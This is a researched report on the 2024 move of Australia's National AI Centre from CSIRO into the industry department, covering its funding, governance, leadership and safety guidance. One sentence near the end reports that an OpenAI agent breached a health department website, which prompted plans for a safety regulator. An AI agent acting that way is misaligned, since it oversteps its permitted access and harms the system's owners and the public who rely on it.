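# The transfer of Australia's National AI Centre from CSIRO to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources

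## The centre's origins in CSIRO and the government's AI policy before the move

Australia's National AI Centre (NAIC), the federal body that helps organisations adopt artificial intelligence responsibly, moved from CSIRO, the national science agency, to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on 1 July 2024. The government had announced the transfer in its Budget that May.

The Morrison Government set up the National AI Centre in CSIRO in December 2021, two and a half years before the move, to bring businesses and AI researchers together. By early 2024 the Albanese Government was considering new legal duties for high-risk AI, and officials in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources were doing that work. The government had decided to ask the centre, still inside CSIRO, for voluntary guidance to go alongside this work.

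### CSIRO, Data61 and the department

The Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO) does research for Australian industry and the wider community. According to the *Encyclopedia of Australian Science and Innovation*, it goes back to an advisory council that began work in 1916 and has had its present name since 1949. Its data and digital arm, Data61, does applied research with partners in government, industry and universities. One of Data61's products, Spark, simulates how a bushfire will spread and had a pilot run in the 2019–20 fire season.

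CSIRO is legally separate from the government that funds it. Under the *Science and Industry Research Act 1949*, as it stood in September 2022, CSIRO is a body corporate, so it can own property, sue and be sued in its own name. Its governing Board consists of the chief executive and seven to nine part-time members whom the Governor-General appoints. The Board decides CSIRO's policy "with respect to any matter". It also appoints the chief executive, after consulting the minister, and the chief executive must follow its directions.

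A department has no board and no legal existence separate from the Commonwealth. Its head, the secretary, is the minister's "principal official policy adviser", in the words of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The secretary must also run the department consistently with government policy. The Department of Finance's *Types of Australian Government Bodies* states that government policies apply to a department automatically, while a corporate body such as CSIRO generally need not comply with them unless the minister issues a direction under the body's own Act or the government makes a formal policy order.

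CSIRO's independence has limits. Under its Act, the minister may give the Board written directions and guidelines, and the Board must ensure that CSIRO follows them. CSIRO and the department also belong to the same ministerial portfolio. A minister could therefore have insisted on something from the centre, but the formal route was in writing, through the Board. In a department, the minister deals directly with the secretary.

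The Act also sets out CSIRO's functions. Its primary functions are to carry out scientific research and to encourage people to use the results of that research. Encouraging the use of other research is a secondary function. A centre that helps a small manufacturer choose and run AI software built overseas would seem to fall mostly under the secondary function. CSIRO could legally host such a centre, but the centre's work was somewhat removed from CSIRO's main work.

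### Why the Morrison Government chose a science agency

Prime Minister Scott Morrison announced the centre on 6 May 2021, in *A modern digital economy to secure Australia's future*, as part of a Digital Economy Strategy worth almost $1.2 billion, including $124.1 million for AI (all amounts are in Australian dollars). The department, then called the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources, published the details in June in *Australia's AI Action Plan* (2021). Melissa Price, the Minister for Science and Technology, launched the centre on 14 December 2021, with Stela Solar of Microsoft as its first director.

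At the launch, Price and CSIRO described the centre's job as connecting businesses with Australia's AI expertise. Neither explained why CSIRO was a better home for it than the department, so the reasons have to be inferred from these descriptions. In *Launch of National Artificial Intelligence Centre to back Australia's AI future*, Price said the centre would coordinate the country's AI expertise and link small and medium businesses with "the talent, knowledge and tools to succeed". CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, spoke of "bridging the gap between industry and our world-leading AI specialists". Jon Whittle, the director of Data61, similarly said in CSIRO's statement of the same day (2021) that Australia had world-class expertise and that its businesses needed a more coordinated way to draw on it.

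This reflected a view that good Australian AI research was failing to reach businesses. The government's AI Action Plan ranked Australia third in the world, after Singapore and Hong Kong, for the citation impact of its AI papers. It also cited a survey in which 63% of businesses had difficulty knowing where to start with AI. On that view, it made sense to put the body connecting researchers and businesses where the researchers were. CSIRO was also taking on $47.3 million of scholarship programs for AI and other emerging technologies, so it already had a role in the wider package.

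The choice of host seems to have caused little argument. The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, objected that the AI package was too small. Its chief executive, Ron Gauci, said a national strategy needed $250 million, about twice what the government had offered, as InnovationAus reported in May 2021. Labor, then in opposition, had promised a similar centre at the 2019 election.

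In the plan, the government grouped its actions under four headings and put the centre under the first, which was about getting businesses to develop and adopt AI. Responsible AI came under the fourth, where the government listed its AI Ethics Principles, a voluntary set of eight from 2019, along with standards work and a review of privacy law. It gave the centre no part in any of this work, although Whittle said at the launch that the centre could help Australia lead the world in ethical AI.

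### What the $53.8 million covered

In the AI Action Plan, the government committed $53.8 million over four years to the centre and four separate "AI and Digital Capability Centres". The capability centres were to be chosen by competition and would give smaller businesses access to AI equipment, training and experts in fields such as robotics. The *Budget Review 2021–22*, written by Parliament's researchers, describes the funding in the same way. Several accounts from 2021 mistakenly attribute the full amount to the National AI Centre alone.

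CSIRO contributed to the early confusion about the centre's funding. Its *2021-22 Federal Budget Statement* (2021) listed $53.8 million "to create the National Artificial Intelligence Centre" but did not mention the other four centres the money was also meant to fund. Denham Sadler's *Govt poaches Microsoft AI head to lead new centre* also attributed the whole sum to the centre when it launched in December.

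Of the $53.8 million total, Price set aside $44 million for the other four centres, with grants of up to $11 million each (*$44 million to build AI and digital capability centres*). That left $9.8 million for everything else. The government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) later gave a lower figure for the National AI Centre itself, $8 million from the 2021–22 Budget, of which $2.6 million fell in 2023–24. The remaining $1.8 million may have covered the cost of running the grants program, though that is a guess. On either figure, the centre's share was less than a fifth of the total.

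InnovationAus reported that by October 2022 only two parts of the plan had started, the centre and the graduate scholarships, and that the government had spent about a third of the first year's money.

| Part of the AI Action Plan | Amount | Position in October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Centre and four Capability Centres | $53.8 million | Centre open; no grant recipients announced for the Capability Centres |
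| AI Solutions to Build a Stronger Australia (joint projects on national problems) | $33.7 million | Never launched |
| Next Generation AI Graduates | $24.7 million | Under way |
| Catalysing the AI Opportunity in our Regions | $12 million | Launched; no grant recipients announced |

(The rows add up to $124.2 million because of rounding.)

The four Capability Centres never opened. The Albanese Government ended the program in the May 2023 Budget and put its funding to other uses, according to the official grants page, *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Capability Centres Grants*. This removed one of the NAIC's planned jobs, which was to keep the centres' work aligned. The NAIC itself continued and received new funding in the same Budget.

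### The Albanese Government turns to safety

Labor won office in May 2022, and Ed Husic became Minister for Industry and Science. On 1 June 2023, he opened a public consultation on whether Australia's laws were adequate to deal with AI. In the release announcing it, *Safe and responsible AI*, he called the problem "a balancing act the whole world is grappling with". The consultation ran until 4 August. The department published the submissions and counted more than 500, over a fifth of them from individuals. Another 345 people attended online town halls, and more than 200 joined roundtables.

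Almost everyone who wrote in wanted the government to do more about the harms of AI, but they disagreed about how. Industry groups mostly preferred to strengthen existing laws, or to have regulators explain how those laws applied. Consumer groups and academics were more likely to want a dedicated AI Act like the one the European Union was then completing. Submitters widely agreed that obligations should rise with risk, so that a firm using AI to sort parcels would face little or no regulation, but they had no common definition of "high risk". Some doubted that anyone could classify general-purpose models, because nobody can list their uses in advance, and some warned that companies left to assess themselves would underestimate the danger.

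In its interim response, published on 17 January 2024, the government accepted that existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent harm from AI. It said it would consider mandatory guardrails, meaning legal duties for those who develop or use AI in high-risk settings. These duties might cover testing before and after release, transparency about when and how a system is used, and accountability, such as naming a person responsible for safety. The government left open whether to amend existing laws or write a new one.

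That would take time, so the government also announced three immediate steps, and it divided them between the two institutions:

- The National AI Centre would work with industry on a voluntary AI Safety Standard.
- The department would work with industry on voluntary labelling and watermarking of AI-generated material.
- The department would set up a temporary group of experts to advise on the mandatory guardrails.

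Companies had told the government that they faced too many sets of AI principles and could not turn them into practical steps. The government therefore asked the centre to combine the existing frameworks into a single source of advice. This suited a body whose job was helping firms adopt AI, but it also changed the centre's role. In 2021 the government had kept the centre apart from its work on responsible AI, and now it wanted the centre to write the main piece of safety guidance for business.

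In its response, the government said that it "will ask" the centre to do this. The wording fits the legal position, since the centre belonged to a body with its own Board, but it shows little by itself because governments also "ask" bodies that they control outright. There is no sign that CSIRO was reluctant.

The department kept responsibility for the mandatory side of the policy. In February 2024, it wrote in *New expert group will help guide the future of safe and responsible AI* that the experts would "advise us" on testing, transparency and accountability. The group's term ran to 30 June 2024, according to GovTech Review's *Government announces AI expert group*. The department's briefing papers for a Senate Estimates hearing on 15 February, at which senators question officials about spending and programs, show that officials were developing options for mandatory guardrails, defining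 "high-risk" AI and looking for laws that might need strengthening. They expected first results in May. The department was also leading a taskforce on the government's own use of AI, jointly with the Digital Transformation Agency. The surviving pages describe the centre as an industry support program with a budget. The witness list shows CSIRO's chief executive, Doug Hilton, separately from the department's officials, as the head of a different organisation.

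CSIRO still had some role in AI policy. In the interim response, the government named CSIRO's chief scientist, Bronwyn Fox, as Australia's member of the panel overseeing an international scientific report on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. That role was limited to scientific advice. On domestic rules, department staff were designing the legal duties while CSIRO staff wrote the voluntary standard, and businesses would eventually have to make sense of both. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) in September 2024, two months after the centre joined the department.

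## The May 2024 decision, the reasons given and the money

The government announced the centre's transfer in the Budget of 14 May 2024, as one part of a measure called "Supporting Safe and Responsible AI". A measure is a single decision to spend, save or raise money, and the government lists each year's measures in Budget Paper No. 2, the Commonwealth of Australia's *Budget Measures* (2024). The entry for this one takes up less than a page. In it, the government promised $39.9 million over five years from 2023–24, in three parts:

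- $21.6 million, spread across the four years from 2024–25, for a "reshaped" National AI Centre and a new AI advisory body, both inside the department
- $15.7 million over two years for policy work, which included coordinating AI regulation across government and reviewing health care, consumer and copyright law
- $2.6 million over three years to deal with national security risks from AI

The Digital Transformation Agency also had to write policies for the government's own use of AI, without extra money.

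The entry does not mention CSIRO. A reader unfamiliar with the centre could take "establish a reshaped National AI Centre" to mean the government was creating a new body. The government also did not explain what "reshaped" meant, or how it would divide the $21.6 million between the centre and the advisory body, which it later abandoned.

### The stated reasons

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave two brief reasons for the move. On its *Budget 2024-25* web page, it wrote of integrating Australia's AI expertise "across AI policy development, programs and outreach". The department also said that joining it would make the centre "the government's flagship organisation for engaging with industry".

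The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave the second explanation in its *Portfolio Budget Statements 2024–25* (2024), the detailed spending plans that ministers send to Parliament with the Budget. It called the centre the Commonwealth's main organisation for engaging with industry and researchers, and said that moving the centre into the department would "better connect AI advice from across Australia with government".

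These reasons overlap, but the first is mostly about the government's outward work, with one organisation making AI policy, running the programs and talking to companies. The second is about the information the government receives, since officials would hear more directly what companies and researchers were telling the centre. The second also has a clearer link to safety policy, because the department gave it just after describing its work on mandatory guardrails and an AI safety standard, and presented the transfer as a complement to that work.

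Both reasons imply that the distance between the centre and the department had caused problems, but the department gave no example. It did not say whether CSIRO had supported the move, or whether ministers had considered leaving the centre where it was and working with it more closely. It also set no test for whether the move had succeeded. The measure falls under the department's science and technology program, for which the department listed "Nil" under material changes resulting from the Budget. The program's performance measures included technology jobs, science outreach and the safety of space launches, but none covered the centre or how many businesses were adopting AI.

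InnovationAus reported the transfer alongside the money for policy work, which it said came as the government "finalises Australia's first ever dedicated AI regulation". The government had said only that it was "developing a pathway" to mandatory guardrails. Information Age, a magazine published by the Australian Computer Society, wrote that both the centre and the expert advisory body were moving out of CSIRO. Only the centre was moving, because the advisory body was new and the department itself had set up the temporary expert group that came before it.

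The department did not give firmer ministerial control as a reason for the move in either document. The move would have had that effect, because a department answers to its minister more directly than CSIRO does. Ministers may have wanted more control once the centre was writing safety guidance for business.

### Why $39.9 million cost the Budget $15.7 million

The $39.9 million is the total value of the activities in the measure. The payments table in Budget Paper No. 2 shows how much each agency's funding would rise or fall as a result. The net increase across all agencies was $15.7 million over five years, about two-fifths of the $39.9 million.

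The department's row in that table shows increases in some years and cuts in others. The Portfolio Budget Statements explain this mix by splitting the row into "administered" and "departmental" money. Administered money is what the department spends on the government's behalf, for example on grants. Departmental money pays for its own operations, including staff.

| $ million | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | Total |
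|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department, administered | −2.6 | −6.4 | −6.4 | −6.2 | 0 | −21.6 |
| Department, departmental | −0.2 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 33.1 |
| **Department, net** | −2.8 | 6.4 | 3.1 | −0.8 | 5.6 | 11.5 |
| Treasury, Health and Attorney-General's departments | 0 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 |
| **All agencies, net** | −2.8 | 10.6 | 3.1 | −0.8 | 5.6 | 15.7 |

(Some figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

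The headline cost was $39.9 million, but the net cost was $15.7 million because the government cut $21.6 million from the department's existing administered funding and the Department of Home Affairs seems to have paid for the $2.6 million of national security work out of its existing budget. The table shows no new money for Home Affairs, and the government said that Home Affairs would meet part of the measure's cost.

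The net cost covers every part of the measure over five years, while the $15.7 million for policy work covers only two. The two totals match because the government cut exactly as much from the department's administered funding as it promised to the centre and the advisory body, leaving only the cost of the policy work. The reshaped centre and the advisory body therefore added nothing to total government spending over the five years.

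The same offset explains the negative figure in 2026–27. The policy money would have run out by then, so the $5.4 million of departmental funding must have been for the centre and the advisory body. The government was cutting $6.2 million of older funding that year, which left the department $0.8 million worse off. In 2027–28 there was no older funding left to cut, so the full $5.6 million appears as an increase.

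CSIRO has no row in the table, although it was losing the centre. This is most likely because the department had been paying for the centre from its own AI programs and passing the money on to CSIRO. The change from administered to departmental funding is consistent with this, since the department would now be running the centre itself. CSIRO's ordinary annual funding fell in the same Budget, from $1,008.7 million to $916.5 million, but the transfer cannot be the main cause because the drop of about $92 million is many times the centre's budget.

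Budget Paper No. 2 gives the period for the $21.6 million as four years, but the department's web page gives it as five. The whole measure runs for five years, so the department may have applied that period to this part of it by mistake.

The department also said its own share of the policy work was $8.5 million over two years, to lead and coordinate the safe and responsible AI agenda. With the $4.2 million for the Treasury, Health and Attorney-General's departments, that makes $12.7 million. The other $3.0 million may have been for the "industry analytical capability" that the government listed under the same heading, though that is a guess.

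### Was it the same money as in 2023?

The government had extended the centre's funding a year earlier, in the May 2023 Budget, as part of a $116.0 million measure called *Growing Australia's Critical Technologies Industries*. It said the centre would support responsible AI by developing "governance and industry capabilities". It did not publish how much of the measure's funding was for the centre.

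The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Hot Issue Brief Index* (2024), the briefing papers for the February 2024 Estimates hearing, records that the extension was worth $21.6 million, on top of the $2.7 million the centre already had for 2023–24. So the government promised the centre $21.6 million in May 2023, and a year later promised the same sum for a reshaped centre and an advisory body.

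The identical figures could be a coincidence, so they don't by themselves show that the government withdrew in 2024 the same money it had granted in 2023. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported its spending on AI programs under a single heading, "Artificial Intelligence Initiatives", in both years' budget papers. The earlier figures are in its *Portfolio Budget Statements* (2023).

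| "Artificial Intelligence Initiatives", $ million | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned in May 2023 | 20.5 | 23.3 | 19.5 | 12.4 | 75.7 |
| As planned in May 2024 | 17.9 | 16.9 | 13.1 | 6.2 | 54.1 |
| Reduction | 2.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 21.6 |

The reductions match the administered cuts in the 2024 measure in every year, which shows where the government found the $21.6 million. According to the February briefing, the heading covered not only the centre but also $17 million for the AI Adopt Program, which was to fund centres that help smaller businesses use AI, and $34.5 million for graduate scholarships. The government could in principle have cut those instead.

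It does not seem to have done so. The two programs and the centre's existing $2.7 million add up to $54.2 million, almost exactly what was left under the heading after the cut. The 2023 extension is the only other item whose size matches the cut.

The figures therefore strongly suggest that the government took back the funding extension it had given the centre in 2023 and reissued the money within the department. No document says so outright. Budget Paper No. 2 says only that the department would meet part of the cost from existing resources. The government also did not explain how it could recover $2.6 million from 2023–24 with less than seven weeks of that financial year left. Perhaps the department had not yet spent it.

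If this reading is right, the centre probably ended up with less money each year. The 2023 extension would have given it $19.0 million over the three years from 2024–25. The 2024 measure would give the centre and the advisory body about $16.0 million to share over the same three years, and the remaining $5.6 million in an extra year, 2027–28.

Even the 2023 money was not new, because the government had funded the whole critical technologies measure by redirecting money within the industry portfolio. Joseph Brookes reported in *Govt backs quantum and AI industries with $101m* (2023) that some of it came from the Morrison Government's AI Action Plan. Brookes calculated that the AI programs had lost about $30 million overall, and that this would help pay for quantum technology.

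### Parliament did not examine the move

The Senate Economics Legislation Committee questioned the department and CSIRO about the Budget on 5 June 2024, but the transcript of the hearing, *Proof Committee Hansard* (2024), contains no discussion of the transfer. In the department's *DISR Estimates Opening Statement* (2024), its secretary, Meghan Quinn, mentioned in a single line "the safe and responsible use of AI", but not the centre.

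At 7:56 pm, the committee reached the program that includes AI. Senators spent most of the next hour and forty minutes on PsiQuantum, a company that the federal and Queensland governments were backing to build a quantum computer in Brisbane. They asked how a contract for legal advice on the deal had grown from $282,000 to $3.28 million, and why a deputy secretary had left the department.

CSIRO's turn came at 9:37 pm, 23 minutes before the hearing was due to end. The chair skipped the opening statement by CSIRO's chief executive, Doug Hilton, to save time. Senators then asked about job cuts, emissions from a planned industrial precinct in the Northern Territory, and GenCost, CSIRO's report on the cost of different kinds of power station.

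Senator David Pocock asked whether the job cuts would reach Data61, the part of CSIRO that housed the centre, and Hilton replied, "There are no plans yet for Data61." That was the closest anyone came to mentioning the centre, which was due to leave CSIRO in less than four weeks. Senator Tim Ayres, answering for the government, defended CSIRO's right to make its own decisions about the cuts, saying it was "independent of government".

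The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Key issues*, published later, lists the topics the committee covered but does not include the centre. The only entry about AI for the industry portfolio is on its use in the resources sector, which came up on 6 June. CSIRO returned for an extra hearing on 1 July, the day the transfer took effect. Most of the topics listed for that hearing were about the cost of nuclear and renewable energy. One was "staffing arrangements", which could have included the centre's staff, but the list gives no details.

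Nobody at the June hearing asked the government to expand on its two brief explanations. This does not show that senators approved of the move. They had little time, and PsiQuantum and the job cuts were more obvious targets.

### What industry groups said

Three industry groups commented on the AI measure in Information Age's report. All discussed the funding or the policy work, and none was quoted on which organisation should run the centre.

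The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) was the most critical, expressing "profound disappointment" and calling the funding "negligible" compared with what other governments were spending. Its chief executive, Simon Bush, said Australia risked becoming "increasingly uncompetitive and unproductive". The association had made much the same complaint about the AI package in 2021.

Helen McHugh, president of the Australian Computer Society (ACS), which represents technology professionals, welcomed the money but said "more must be done" to help businesses, governments and society deal with AI. DIGI, whose members include Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, was the most positive. It praised the investment in industry analysis and policy coordination, a $15.7 million part of the measure that was separate from the centre's funding.

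The groups' remarks do not make clear whether they had no objection to the transfer or simply cared more about the amount of money.

Others noticed that much of the money was not new. SmartCompany, a business news site, pointed out that the previous Budget had already extended the centre, so the measure was not an entirely new investment. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering, ATSE (2024), said more broadly that many of the Budget's industry and science initiatives relied on existing departmental resources. The AIIA could have used this to strengthen its case. Information Age averaged the headline figure to $8 million a year, but the net increase in spending was only about $3.1 million a year.

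## What changed in the centre's work, staff and leadership

The centre brought most of its activities with it from CSIRO when it joined the department on 1 July 2024, and its work changed gradually after that. The two largest later changes were to its guidance for business and its role with the AI Adopt centres. Both resulted more from separate government decisions than from the move.

### The centre's work before and after

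| Function | After 1 July 2024 | Did the move cause the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Network | Continued until at least November 2024; present status unclear | Unclear |
| Reports on AI in Australia | Continued, with CSIRO as a partner | No real change |
| Directory of AI suppliers | The aim continued; the fate of the directory is unclear | Unclear |
| AI Sprint competition | Seems to have ended | No evidence that it did |
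| Guidance for business | Grew | No, the government asked for it in January 2024 |
| Support for AI Adopt centres | Began around the time of the move and later grew | Partly |

While it was part of CSIRO, the centre ran the Responsible AI Network with ten partner organisations, which helped it advise businesses in areas such as law, governance and technical design. CSIRO listed Standards Australia, the Gradient Institute, several industry groups and its own Data61 among the partners. Standards Australia wanted more businesses to use technical standards, and the Gradient Institute trained organisations that operate AI systems.

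The network moved to the department with the centre, as InnovationAus journalist Brandon How reported in *AI adoption centres finally unveiled*. The centre was still convening it in November 2024. The centre's 2026 description of its work lists promoting responsible AI practices but does not name the network. The network may have closed, or the centre may now treat it as part of that broader work.

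The four AI Adopt centres were new. Outside organisations run them with government grants, giving small and medium businesses free training in using AI. Husic announced them while the National AI Centre was leaving CSIRO. They shared $16.3 million, and each concentrated on different industries. The largest grant, $5 million, went to a group led by Digital Transformation Australia and the ARM Hub, a robotics organisation, to help manufacturers. The smallest, $3.1 million, went to elevenM, a privacy and cybersecurity consultancy that planned a software tool to guide small firms from designing an AI system through to overseeing it in use.

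At first, the only link How reported between these centres and the National AI Centre was that the four centres would take part in the Responsible AI Network. The link became stronger with the National AI Plan, the government's AI strategy of December 2025. According to ARM Hub, the plan put the whole AI Adopt Program under the National AI Centre's oversight and made the National AI Centre responsible for coordinating all four centres. The National AI Centre says only that it "supports" them.

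This was close to the centre's original job of aligning the four planned Capability Centres, which never opened. The Morrison Government had intended the centre to do that job from within CSIRO, so moving it to the department was not strictly necessary. The move probably made the work easier, though, because the department already funded the AI Adopt Program and, from July 2024, also housed the body best placed to coordinate it.

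Guidance for business has also become a larger part of the centre's work since the move, and now includes templates and practical examples. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard came out after the move, but the centre probably did much of the work on it in CSIRO, because the government asked for the standard more than five months before the centre left.

There is little evidence on whether the centre's smaller activities changed. AI Sprint was a three-month competition that helped AI startups turn ideas into prototypes they could demonstrate. The centre no longer lists it, but a three-month competition would have ended even without the transfer. CSIRO's web page for the network invited companies to nominate themselves for a "discoverability platform", in effect a directory of AI suppliers. The centre still says it connects businesses with local AI suppliers, but doesn't say whether it uses the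 same directory.

The centre's 2026 description omits two of CSIRO's early ambitions for it, which were to be a focal point for international partnerships and to recruit a core group of "foundational partners". Google became one of these partners for the Responsible AI Network. The department was drafting rules for AI companies, which might have made it more wary of such an arrangement, but nobody seems to have given that as a reason for dropping it.

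### Who the centre answers to

On 30 June 2024, the centre's last day in CSIRO, several layers of management separated its director from the minister, Husic. CSIRO's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) shows who held the posts. Jon Whittle ran Data61, which was part of executive director Elanor Huntington's digital portfolio. Huntington reported to the chief executive, Doug Hilton, who reported to the Board, and the Board dealt with Husic.

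Two officials now appear to stand between the head of the centre and the minister, where there used to be three managers and a board. The witness list for the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's Budget hearing in June 2026 included the centre's executive director, Lee Hickin, and deputy executive director, Brett Szmajda, under the science and technology program. Simon Writer was the program's acting deputy secretary, and above him were the acting secretary, Julia Pickworth, and the minister, Tim Ayres. The list is not a formal record of reporting lines, but its order matches the department's usual structure, which runs from ministers to the secretary, the deputy secretaries and then the divisions (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Download our organisation chart*, 2026).

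At the same hearing, a senator asked whether CSIRO had asked to cut its staff or the minister's office had directed it to. Huntington, by then CSIRO's acting chief executive, replied, "Our board is the accountable authority for CSIRO". Hickin could not say the same of the centre, because the secretary and the minister are now responsible for its budget and staffing.

Within the department, the centre is separate from the Technology and Digital Policy division. The two had separate entries on the June 2026 witness list, and the centre had its own entry on a departmental chart dated 2 February (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). The department had promised to integrate its AI expertise, and it seems to have done so by putting the centre and the policy staff under the same deputy secretary, without merging them.

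### Staff

It is not clear how many people worked at the centre in CSIRO, or how many of them moved. The letter that opens CSIRO's annual report does not include the centre's departure in its list of the year's significant organisational changes. This may be because the transfer took effect one day after the reporting year ended. The centre was also very small compared with CSIRO, which had an average staff of about 5,300 in 2025–26.

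The Budget gives a rough idea of the centre's size. The 2024 measure provided $5 million to $6 million a year for the centre and the AI advisory body together. At an assumed $200,000 a year per employee for salary and overheads, that would pay for fewer than 30 people, and fewer still after spending on events, research and publications. Later funding could have changed this.

### From Stela Solar to Lee Hickin

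Stela Solar, the centre's first director, left on 15 November 2024, four and a half months after the transfer. Solar announced the departure on LinkedIn, writing, "I gave it my all and I'm proud of that." Husic praised Solar's team for its work on the country's first AI safety standards, How reported in *Gig guide*. Within a month, Solar had joined the consulting firm Accenture to lead its data and AI work in Australia, How reported in a later *Gig Guide*.

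Apart from the timing, there is no evidence that Solar left because of the move, although a director hired by a research agency might not want to become a departmental official. Solar had been in the job for almost three years and had previously spent more than ten at Microsoft, so a return to the private sector was hardly surprising.

It is unclear who led the centre between Solar's departure and Hickin's appointment. Press reports of the two events did not name an interim head, though presumably an official in the department acted in the role. Husic announced Hickin's appointment on LinkedIn on the weekend of 15 and 16 March 2025, according to Startup Daily's *Artificial intelligence expert Lee Hickin departs Microsoft to become National AI Centre director* (2025). The gap was therefore at least four months, and longer if Hickin started after the announcement. The centre spent much of its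 first year in the department without a permanent leader, which makes it harder to judge the effect of the move itself in that period.

Hickin also came from Microsoft, after 18 years there in two stints, as iTnews reported in *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO*. Solar had worked on sales and strategy for Microsoft's AI products, whereas Hickin had been the company's chief technology officer for Australia and New Zealand and had then worked on AI policy across Asia. Hickin had also led the Asian part of Microsoft's responsible AI team, sat on the board of Singapore's AI Verify, and helped found a New South Wales government committee that reviews AI projects.

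This experience suited a centre that now wrote safety guidance and worked beside policy officials. But one appointment is weak evidence of the transfer's effect, and the government might have chosen the same person if the centre had stayed in CSIRO. iTnews reported that Hickin would oversee the centre's "development of AI policy". That seems overstated, since the department has a separate division for technology policy and the centre does not list policymaking among its duties.

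Husic stopped being minister on 12 May 2025, two months after announcing the appointment. Hickin stayed on under Ayres and was still in charge in June 2026.

### What stayed with CSIRO

The Budget measure moved only the centre. Data61 and its AI researchers remained in CSIRO after July 2024, as did the graduate programs, which pay for scholarships and place students in industry-led research projects. CSIRO had said the centre had "strong ties" with these programs.

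CSIRO soon expanded its own work on responsible AI. In December 2024, Husic launched the Responsible AI Research Centre in Adelaide, a joint project of Data61 and the University of Adelaide's Australian Institute for Machine Learning. CSIRO, the university and the South Australian Government together contributed an initial $20 million, nearly as much as the $21.6 million the federal government had promised the National AI Centre and the advisory body over four years.

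The research centre does scientific work that the National AI Centre was never set up to do. Husic and Close, in *New research centre supporting safe and responsible AI*, listed four research themes:

- tracing AI-generated content back to trusted sources, to counter misinformation
- the safety of AI that acts in the physical world, as in robotics
- systems that can recognise the limits of their own knowledge and express uncertainty
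- systems that understand cause and effect, so that they can explain their actions

Husic said that the research centre would add to the government's efforts on AI risk, alongside a "revitalised" National AI Centre and the planned mandatory guardrails. The announcement gave the National AI Centre no role in running the new body or sharing its findings with businesses. If the National AI Centre had still been in Data61, it would have been the obvious choice to share them. It may do some of this anyway, but no formal arrangement is apparent.

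### Did the centre lose touch with researchers?

The original case for putting the centre in CSIRO was that it would be close to AI researchers. In the department, it has to reach them through partnerships, at least some of which have worked. According to Sinha (2025), in *Australia's AI ecosystem growing with 1,533 contributing companies, report finds*, the centre and CSIRO jointly produced a study of the Australian AI industry in June 2025, a year after the move. They identified 1,533 companies contributing to the industry, 170 of them less than two years old.

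The acknowledgements in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2025) also suggest this. They list staff at CSIRO, academics from several universities, including Melbourne, Western Sydney and the University of Technology Sydney, and someone from elevenM, which leads one of the AI Adopt centres.

One joint report does not prove that the centre's access to CSIRO researchers is as good as it was before the transfer. Inside Data61, staff could consult a researcher informally, and there would be little public evidence if they had lost that contact. CSIRO will also have less capacity to help, because it is cutting 300 to 350 research roles. However, no researcher or business seems to have complained publicly that the centre had become cut off.

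The centre's view of its job has changed more clearly. CSIRO said the centre brought together "partners from government, industry and the research sector". In 2026, the centre describes its work without using the word "research". It probably still has access to researchers, but connecting them with businesses is no longer its main purpose.

### The centre's role in 2026

The National AI Centre now calls itself the government's "lead body helping organisations understand and use AI safely". It focuses on "practical uptake", by which it means helping organisations move from curiosity about AI to experiments and then to uses that add value. It also says it plays a key role in delivering the National AI Plan.

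The institutions around the centre have changed since Hickin appeared on the June 2026 witness list. On 15 July, the government set up an Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department to coordinate AI work across agencies and to design and legislate a new Australian AI standard. In November, the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026).

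There is no sign that either decision has moved the centre or altered its duties. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page names the industry department as a close partner but does not mention the centre. The new office is working on legal requirements, such as energy and water standards for large data centres, while the National AI Centre gives businesses non-binding advice.

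## How the move connected the centre to policy on AI safety

The National AI Centre published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard on 5 September 2024, about nine weeks after joining the department. On the same day, the department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, nine of which closely matched those in the standard. Work on both documents had started well before the move, and one outside organisation had helped with both, so the move may not be what brought the centre's work into line with policy.

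### Who wrote the voluntary standard

The centre developed the standard with Data61, the Gradient Institute and the Human Technology Institute, a research group at the University of Technology Sydney. In the standard's acknowledgements, the centre also thanked members of its Responsible AI Network, such as the consumer group Choice, for their advice. Several regulators, including those for competition and online safety, reviewed the draft.

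The centre worked on the standard for more than five months in CSIRO, then had at most two months in the department before the standard's cover date of August 2024. It may have started before the government asked for the standard, because it accessed one of the standard's sources on 12 December 2023, though it could have taken that reference from another project. It is unclear how much the text changed after the move.

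### The voluntary and mandatory guardrails

In the standard, the centre asked organisations to:

1. make someone accountable for AI, and publish how this works
2. set up a process for finding and reducing risks
3. protect their AI systems and check the quality and origin of the data
4. test systems before using them and monitor them afterwards
5. make sure that people can oversee a system and intervene
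6. tell people when they are dealing with AI, or when it affects a decision about them
7. let people challenge how AI is used and what it decides
8. share information with the other companies that supply or use a system
9. keep records that would let outsiders check compliance
10. consult the people a system affects, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness

The centre wrote mainly for "deployers", organisations that use AI to provide a product or service, because they needed guidance most. It left detailed advice for AI developers to a later version.

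The mandatory guardrails would have covered both groups, but only in high-risk settings. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a paper by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, set out three ways to make them law. Parliament could add them to existing laws one field at a time, pass a framework law and amend other laws to fit it, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy.

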